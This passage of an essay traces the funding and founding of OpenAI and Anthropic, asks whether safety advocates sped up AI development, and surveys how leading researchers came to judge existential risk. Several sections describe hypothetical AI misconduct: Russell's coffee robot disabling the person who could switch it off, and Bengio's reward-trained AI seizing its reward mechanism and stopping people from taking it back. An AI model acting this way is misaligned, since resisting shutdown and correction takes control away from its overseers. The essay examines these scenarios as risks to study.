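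The grant came more than a year after the launch, so it cannot have created OpenAI. Someone who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that without it OpenAI would most likely have needed new money and become a for-profit company sooner. A reply suggested that OpenAI might have run out of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019. The grant was large for the nonprofit, whose best-known donor, Musk, gave at least $38 million in all.

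It bought some influence, though apparently not much over the company's structure. During the September 2017 negotiations, Altman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit and might offer more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but there was no firm commitment. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board.

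### The people who left

Dario Amodei became OpenAI's vice-president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left in December 2020, several colleagues followed over the next few months, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among the founders. They included Daniela Amodei, who had managed safety and policy teams, Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3.

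Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 podcast he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to argue with someone else's. As a founder, he has obvious reasons to describe the departure this way, but his account fits what the group had worked on. The first belief is as important as the second, because the group left to build powerful models of its own.

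In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed MIRI and DeepMind. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology.

The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's most famous donor at the time. His companies supplied about $500 million, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic raised in the two rounds. FTX collapsed that November, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried may have wanted safer AI, a profit or both, since he argued for making as much money as possible to give it away.

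Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, according to The Standard. Khaleej Times describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. He was also an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic.

His denial may still be sincere, because effective altruism has no formal membership to give up and people change their minds. The denial also helps Anthropic, since the FTX fraud made the association embarrassing and the Trump administration has made it a political liability. But his current view of himself has little bearing on how the company began. In 2021 he shared the movement's concern about AI, had close personal ties to one of its leaders and took money from some of its largest donors.

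### Motive, money and staff

Ideas about AI safety were part of the motive for founding both companies. OpenAI's founding also involved rivalry and a dispute over who should have control. Anthropic's founders had worked on safety and left OpenAI together because they disagreed with it about how to develop AI, though most of the public record of that split comes from them.

The two companies differed more clearly in their early funding. OpenAI's best-known early donor was Elon Musk, who feared AI and had become interested in the subject through Hassabis. The organised safety movement gave OpenAI money only after it launched, whereas Anthropic got most of its early money from people who also funded that movement.

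OpenAI recruited its first staff mainly from mainstream deep learning, and safety-minded researchers such as Amodei and Christiano joined later. Anthropic began with researchers who already cared about safety, but they had learned to build large models at OpenAI and Google. The safety movement's share of the funding shrank at both companies. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, far more than Open Philanthropy had granted it. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than five times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds combined.

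## Would AGI development have happened without these people?

Fears about superintelligence helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Shane Legg's contacts helped DeepMind get its first funding, but this doesn't show that AGI development depended on these thinkers. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers describing a telephone with the US patent office. Bell got the patent, but if he had given up that winter, people would still have had telephones, probably within a few years.

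### Looking for substitutes

One way to test a causal claim about history is to ask, for each contribution, who else came closest to doing the same thing for other reasons. If nobody came close, the contribution may have decided the outcome. Otherwise, its absence would have changed only when or how the outcome came about, such as which company owned the technology and what its leaders said it was for.

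A substitute for a paper or company has to have arisen independently of it. A company that copied OpenAI shows how quickly others could follow, but not how soon they would have started on their own. Papers tend to have closer substitutes than companies do, because many researchers read the same literature, while few people can raise a hundred million dollars for a project without a product.

Delays do not simply add up, because a company can train a large language model only when the method exists, the chips are cheap enough and somebody is willing to pay. The date depends on whichever comes last. Suppose the method is ready in 2017, the chips in 2019 and a funder in 2015. The model then arrives in 2019. If that funder had never existed and the next one appeared in 2018, the model would still arrive in 2019. If the next one appeared in 2022, the model would arrive that year, three years late,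 although the funding was delayed by seven.

### Deep learning without the mailing lists

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes these numbers so that the program makes fewer mistakes. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

A few researchers kept developing this approach through long periods when most of their colleagues thought it was a dead end. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, a way of working out how much each parameter contributed to an error. Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published a network that could retain information over long sequences. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal trained a network to predict the next word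 of a text, the task on which OpenAI later trained its GPT models. These researchers had large ambitions, reflected in the title of a 2007 chapter by Bengio and LeCun, "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI".

The hardware came from video games. Nvidia designed graphics processors to draw images quickly, and in 2007 it released software that let scientists use them for other calculations. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network on two gaming cards and entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By then Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado had already started Google Brain, a deep-learning group at Google. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, were trying to improve machine translation when they introduced the transformer,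 the design behind nearly all large language models. It compares all the words in a passage with each other at once instead of reading them in order, which suits graphics processors well.

The largest exception is Schmidhuber. Legg wrote his doctorate at IDSIA, where Schmidhuber was a director, and Schmidhuber contributed a chapter on self-improving machines to Ben Goertzel's book on AGI. But his main work on neural networks came earlier, and the influence ran mostly from his laboratory to the AGI circle. Google Brain is a partial exception, because Ng already hoped for human-level AI before he joined Google. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, but in 2012 he was a student in Hinton's group. The transformer paper has no obvious connection to the AGI or safety circles.

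Google's leaders were also interested in AGI before DeepMind existed. Larry Page said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. He meant a search engine that could understand any question, which is close to what developers now want chatbots to be.

### Scaling laws

The circles have a stronger claim to two later results. One, from OpenAI, concerns a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When data and computing power are plentiful,

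loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^(−0.076) is about 0.95. The loss also falls as a power of the amount of data and of computing power, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. The shape of the network hardly mattered, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40.

The 5% gain from doubling a model's size was small, but its regularity was valuable because a company could now estimate what a very expensive model would achieve before paying for it. For ten times as much computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times as large, trained on only about twice as much data. They cautioned that nobody yet knew how much a lower loss would improve models' performance on useful tasks.

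OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models of this size to the advice to put most of the extra computing power into parameters. Extrapolating from smaller models remained useful. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

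Of the paper's ten authors, Dario Amodei, who guided the project, had the clearest earlier ties to safety circles. He, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic the following year, but this doesn't show that they came from those circles. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) credits Open Philanthropy with part of his funding, but that paper came out a year later. The ten authors also thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for discussions and feedback. Other authors, such as Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first GPT models, came from ordinary deep learning.

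The scaling laws also had a very close substitute. More than two years earlier, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar curves in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Kaplan and colleagues described this as among the work closest to theirs, and noted that another paper with similar predictions appeared just after they had finished. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) belongs to another line of research that took Baidu's findings as its nearest predecessor. Amodei had worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and 2015 with some of the 2017 paper's authors, so this substitute is not fully independent. But the connection suggests that he learned about scaling in an ordinary industrial laboratory.

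The Baidu team had found that data should grow faster than model size, so their advice would have led to different models. OpenAI's recipe was partly wrong. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind with refining it in 2022. They concluded that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate.

Someone would therefore have published a scaling law by about 2020. It is less certain that anyone would have bet so much money on one. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion and Google 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. At that pace, other companies would have matched GPT-3 about a year after it appeared. That estimate is probably too short, because Nvidia's model copied GPT-2's design and Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor.

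### Learning from human preferences

The other result came directly out of the worry about AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a machine to do things that people can recognise but cannot define in a formula. They cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of the concern that a machine's objective may differ from what people want.

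Their method repeats three steps.

1. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
2. A second neural network learns to give every clip a score that predicts these choices. If the clips score *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.
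3. The program practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its reward.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. The results on Atari games were mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. But the method was cheap. For one Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

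At least four of the six authors had strong links to the circles this history has followed: Legg, Amodei, Christiano, and Jan Leike, who had studied with Marcus Hutter. Several kept working on the idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 follow-up by Leike, Legg, Amodei and others, and a 2020 paper on summarising text whose authors include Amodei and Christiano. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in nearly the same way.

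Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of safety research changing the course of the industry, because it helped turn a program that continued any text into a product people wanted to use. But it had forerunners. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group in France and collected comparisons much as Aaron Wilson and others had in 2012. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in Texas had trained programs with human feedback since 2009. These earlier researchers had worked on simpler tasks, and the 2017 team made the method practical for deep learning.

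Chatbot developers could also have done without the work on preferences for a while. In 2021, Google researchers trained a language model on many tasks written as instructions, and it became much better at following new ones. Without the preference work, the first popular chatbots would probably have been cruder and might have arrived somewhat later.

### Did safety advocates start the race they feared?

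In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warned about AI "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He says they gave entrepreneurs a reason to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would bring enormous power. He cites the donors who backed DeepMind, the $30 million grant to OpenAI and the FTX money in Anthropic. He also cites a 2015 AI safety conference where Elon Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter months before they co-founded OpenAI. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists also invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences.

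Landau-Taylor says this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both thought it quite possible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is his own recollection, published twelve years later.

Critics who agree on little else accuse the people who warn about existential risk from AI of speeding up its development. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, holds that those most vocal about the risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses them of doing their best to accelerate the technology. Some insiders accept part of the charge. When the team that runs LessWrong closed its shared office in Berkeley, one member wrote in *Shutting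 Down the Lightcone Offices* that the community seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Rationalists who have debated the size of this effect offer guesses from several months to more than a decade. At least two have suggested about five years, but none has a method that would let others check the figure.

*agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, makes the related claim that the way people talk about AI is "downstream of 50 people" in a small subculture. This claim is easier to defend because it concerns vocabulary and scenarios, which a small group can shape without affecting when AGI arrives.

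Landau-Taylor shows many connections between safety advocates and AI companies, but he does not ask what other companies would have done. He also sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon. If he is right, the advocates have so far hastened a useful technology rather than the catastrophe they feared. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, readers objected that he treats a divided movement as unified and says little about technical safety research, which many of them consider the main reason to buy time.

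A common reply to the accusation is that other firms had the means. Google had the transformer, its own AI chips and more money than OpenAI. By 2021 it also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not release. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, left that year in frustration. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google was slow partly because it had a profitable search business to protect, so without OpenAI, development might have been delayed longer than a comparison of technical ability suggests, though it is hard to believe that every company would have held back indefinitely.

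A later start might also have led to faster progress afterwards. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world in which nobody ever worried about AGI. The 2012 image-recognition result and the transformer still happen, but companies discover the value of scale years later, when chips are much better, and then race through several generations of models with little thought for safety. The author concedes that the story is not evidence. It also assumes that chips would have improved at much the same rate, although in reality the AI boom paid for some of that improvement. A late start would have gained less time if chip progress depended less on the boom.

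Defenders also argue that having cautious developers at the frontier is worth some acceleration, because they can study the most advanced models and show competitors what is practical. The work on human preferences supports this argument, since it needed researchers who cared about safety and had access to a leading laboratory. But it also shows a difficulty with the argument, because it made the models easier to sell.

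*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model that counts against adding another laboratory. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk that AGI brings disaster rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect that building AGI would leave them worse off. A firm like Anthropic might still help if it cared much more about safety than its rivals or brought in money that would otherwise have gone to something harmless. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic, on balance, did either.

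### China and Meta

Laboratories outside these circles are the closest thing to a control group, but they are a poor one because their leaders could all see what DeepMind and OpenAI were doing.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had begun work on the plan before the second match, but the victories helped make AI a matter of national prestige. Goertzel's AGI conference had also brought direct contact with China when it met in Beijing in 2013.

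Of China's well-known AI companies, DeepSeek has the most independent funding and staff. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT appeared, and he hired mainly from Chinese universities. He founded DeepSeek in 2023 and named AGI as its aim. He was interested in AI before then, but DeepSeek followed OpenAI in its timing, its stated aim and its choice of large language models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors only in 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI.

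Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher, is a less familiar case but better evidence of independence. He left the University of California in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He has long argued that larger models trained on more data will not produce general intelligence. Like LeCun and Bengio, he seems to have adopted the goal of building AGI through academic research. But he has not built a leading commercial model, so his example is better evidence that researchers would have pursued AGI without these thinkers than that companies would have raced to build it.

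Meta developed its ability to build AI independently of these thinkers and adopted AGI as a stated goal late. The company, then called Facebook, set up its AI laboratory in December 2013 under LeCun, who dismisses fears of an AI takeover and dislikes the term AGI. Its researchers would have built large neural networks for translation, advertising and moderating posts regardless of what anyone wrote on LessWrong. Yet in May 2022 Meta released a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and described its performance as roughly equal to GPT-3's. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence. He told an interviewer that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers wanted to work on more ambitious problems. By then, a company that did not claim to be building AGI was at a disadvantage in hiring.

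Meta and the Chinese companies are therefore evidence that powerful language models would probably have been developed without the early AGI and safety circles. They are much weaker evidence that so many executives would have called the goal AGI, or pursued it so soon.

### A judgement on each contribution

The estimates in the last column of the table are judgements. The estimate for large language models ranges from the one-year gap in model size to the five years some insiders suggest. None of these contributions looks likely to have determined whether anyone would build such systems.

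| Contribution | Nearest substitute | What its absence would plausibly have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The term AGI and its conferences | "Human-level AI", or Mark Gubrud's earlier use of the same phrase | Stated goal only |
| DeepMind | Google Brain, Facebook's laboratory and university groups in reinforcement learning | Timing, mainly of game-playing AI, and the stated goal |
| OpenAI's bet on very large language models | Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Timing, by about one to five years |
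| Scaling laws | Hestness and colleagues at Baidu | Timing, by about a year or less |
| Learning from human preferences | Akrour, Wilson, Knox and Stone, and Google's training on instructions | Timing, by perhaps a year or two, and the quality of early chatbots |
| ChatGPT | Character.AI and Google's LaMDA | Timing, by months or perhaps two years |
| Anthropic | The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Timing, slightly, and how much leading companies say and do about safety |

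## Did mainstream AI researchers come to share the worry independently?

Other companies would probably have built large language models without the early AGI and safety circles. It is harder to tell whether established researchers would have become alarmed without those circles. In 2009, a group of leading researchers examined the idea of an intelligence explosion, and most found it unconvincing.

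Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened them the year before, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Peter Stone and Oren Etzioni. None came from the Singularity Institute or Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The members corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009.

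In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs gave no reasons for thinking them unlikely. Members did agree that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was.

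Bart Selman of Cornell, the other chair, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Selman was in a good position to know, and he attributes the change to progress in the laboratory rather than to anyone's arguments. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out at about that time, so the two causes are hard to separate.

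Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced Stanford's long-running study of AI's effects back to the panel. In that study's first report, Stone and colleagues (2016) found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. AI researchers could therefore examine the long-term future of AI without help from the mailing lists, but at first they were much less worried than the people on those lists.

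### The 2015 letter

The early safety circle and mainstream AI researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before. Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk attended, along with researchers from universities and the main AI companies.

The open letter that came out of the meeting called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed it. The letter was mild enough that someone who expected superintelligence in two centuries, or never, could sign it in good conscience. LeCun signed it even though he rejected the fear of an AI takeover.

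The meeting probably mattered more for the money and respectability it brought. Musk gave the institute $10 million within days, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, many in ordinary computer science departments. Members of the small group had organised the meeting and found the donor, and the professors now had a reason to work on the subject.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had given the public a false picture of what experts believed. In March 2016 the AAAI sent its fellows a one-question survey on his behalf, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows (41%) replied.

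| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

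The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responded in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had replied "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They pointed out that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away, and that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

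Dafoe and Russell were right about the missing question. But the poll showed that hardly any of these senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, which was worth knowing in 2016. Dafoe and Russell made the survey they preferred sound stronger than it was. Bostrom had written to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

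Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but otherwise held his ground. Dafoe signed as a Yale professor but was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so the exchange was not simply between a critic and the mainstream.

### Russell

Of the eminent researchers who came to worry, Russell has the best claim to have done so independently. The 1995 first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, ended with a section called "What if we do succeed?" At the time, Bostrom was a student and Yudkowsky was a teenager.

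Russell knew of the outsiders' arguments several years before he began to campaign. The third edition of his textbook, published at the end of 2009, discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI and Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument.

Russell stated his own version on the website Edge in 2014. If a machine optimises a goal that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes, because even a tiny gain towards the goal justifies any change to things the goal doesn't include. A machine told only to maximise a harvest would drain a river for one more sack of grain. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," Russell wrote. Norbert Wiener made this point in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell credit him with it. Russell's version puts it in the language of optimisation.

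Russell's remedy came more clearly from his own research. Since the late 1990s he had worked on programs that infer people's goals from their behavior. In 2016 he and three colleagues at Berkeley used a similar idea to show why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
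- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The machine does best by waiting, as long as it is unsure what the owner wants and trusts the owner to know. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. If the owner often made mistakes, the machine might do better to ignore the owner. This result doesn't depend on the mailing lists, though people on them had been discussing the problem for years.

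### Hinton and Bengio

Long before Hinton became famous for his own warnings about AI, he knew Bostrom's argument. The two talked at a Royal Society meeting in 2015, and Raffi Khatchadourian described the conversation in *The New Yorker*. Hinton did not expect the kind of AI Bostrom warned about before 2070, but he was gloomy about its consequences. He thought governments would use it to terrorise people, and he saw few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

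By 2023, the main change was in the expected date of superhuman AI. Hinton left Google that May and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away." He changed his mind partly because of his own attempts to work out how brains learn. Many identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then combine the changes to their parameters, so that every copy has what all of them learned. This is far faster than explaining things in sentences, as people have to do.

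Hinton also thought GPT-4 might have a better method of learning than the brain. The model had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in the brain, yet it stored far more facts than any one person knows. The comparison is suggestive at most, because GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people learn many things from a handful of examples.

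His reasons for expecting a more intelligent machine to be dangerous are less his own, and largely repeat Omohundro's and Bostrom's point about machines seeking control. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

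Bengio's change of mind was larger. In 2018 he told the writer Martin Ford that scenarios of machines taking over were not realistic given how researchers built AI, though he saw no harm in a few people studying them. He has since said that he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) without feeling much urgency. ChatGPT made the risk seem more urgent to him. In a talk quoted by International Business Times, he said he had expected human-level AI in "decades or centuries" but now thought it might take only a few years. He has also written that researchers, himself included, find it hard to accept that their life's work might do harm.

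In a 2023 essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise, Bengio began with two assumptions. The first was that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in principle. The second was that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it can read faster, remember more and copy itself. He concluded that somebody could build a superintelligent machine with goals of its own. The first danger he described could arise without any mistake by the designers, since a person who wanted to cause mass death could tell the machine to do it. The second comes from reinforcement learning, a field close to his own. A machine trained to collect rewards might seize control of the mechanism that gives them out, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back.

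The argument was available to Hinton and Bengio years before they became alarmed, partly because of early safety writers. New systems persuaded them that it was urgent. Without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio would still have seen GPT-4 and could have found much the same argument in Alan Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good. But they would have had to look for it, and they would have found fewer researchers already working on the problem.

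### LeCun

LeCun had the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio, and similar training. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He remains unconvinced that AI threatens humanity, and in 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea was "complete B.S."

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave this drive to some social animals, including humans, because it helped them reproduce, but that engineers have no reason to build it into machines.

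Russell replied in an online debate that October with a deliberately simple case. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person may switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 1 − *p* to 1. A robot that maximises its reward therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

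LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but answered that the case matters only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines are foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said engineers would add a penalty for harming people, and add another if the machine found a way round it. He often compares this with the jet engine, which became safe through decades of refinement rather than a theory worked out beforehand.

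This disagreement is about engineering. LeCun expects early machines to be weak enough for people to learn from their failures. Russell and Bengio fear that a flaw may show up only once a machine can stop people from correcting it. Who is right depends a good deal on how gradually capabilities grow, which the coffee robot example cannot show.

LeCun's other main argument is that large language models are the wrong approach to human-level AI. If each word has a small independent chance *e* of making an answer go wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1%, that is about 37% after 100 words and less than 1% after 500. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a model can notice an error and go back to correct it. Developers have since trained models to do this, so the argument has held up less well than the one about motives.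 LeCun would rather build machines that predict the consequences of possible actions and choose among those actions under fixed constraints, a design he set out in 2022.

He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and Meta stood to lose from strict rules on the models it gave away. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not refute them. His dissent at least shows that understanding neural networks well does not always lead people to fear them.

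### What the surveys found

Surveys represent the profession's views better than three famous men do. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences.

The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, about 21% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level machines would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with extinction as the example (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017)). The questionnaire included an excerpt from Russell's article on Edge, so some respondents may have first encountered his argument there. Even so, only 29% thought the intelligence-explosion argument was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely.

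In 2022 the median was 5% again. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another survey that found 2% with a similar question. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

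The most recent survey dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, gives the figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

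The median had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People favour round numbers when they guess, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. The mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The respondents also disagreed widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one here. Researchers who study the automation of AI research are also divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 of them, found that they disagreed over whether an intelligence explosion will happen at all.

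More recent polls are small. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

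Nine out of ten people asked did not answer the December 2024 survey. Of those who did, 51% gave at least 10%, but the share among everyone asked could in principle be anywhere from about 5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if all of them would have given at least 10%.

In *FAQ*, Grace uses the 2023 survey to offer reasons to think that the truth is nowhere near these extremes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or hardly at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%. Committed safety researchers cannot have produced that figure, though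 people who think the subject is silly may still have ignored the invitation.

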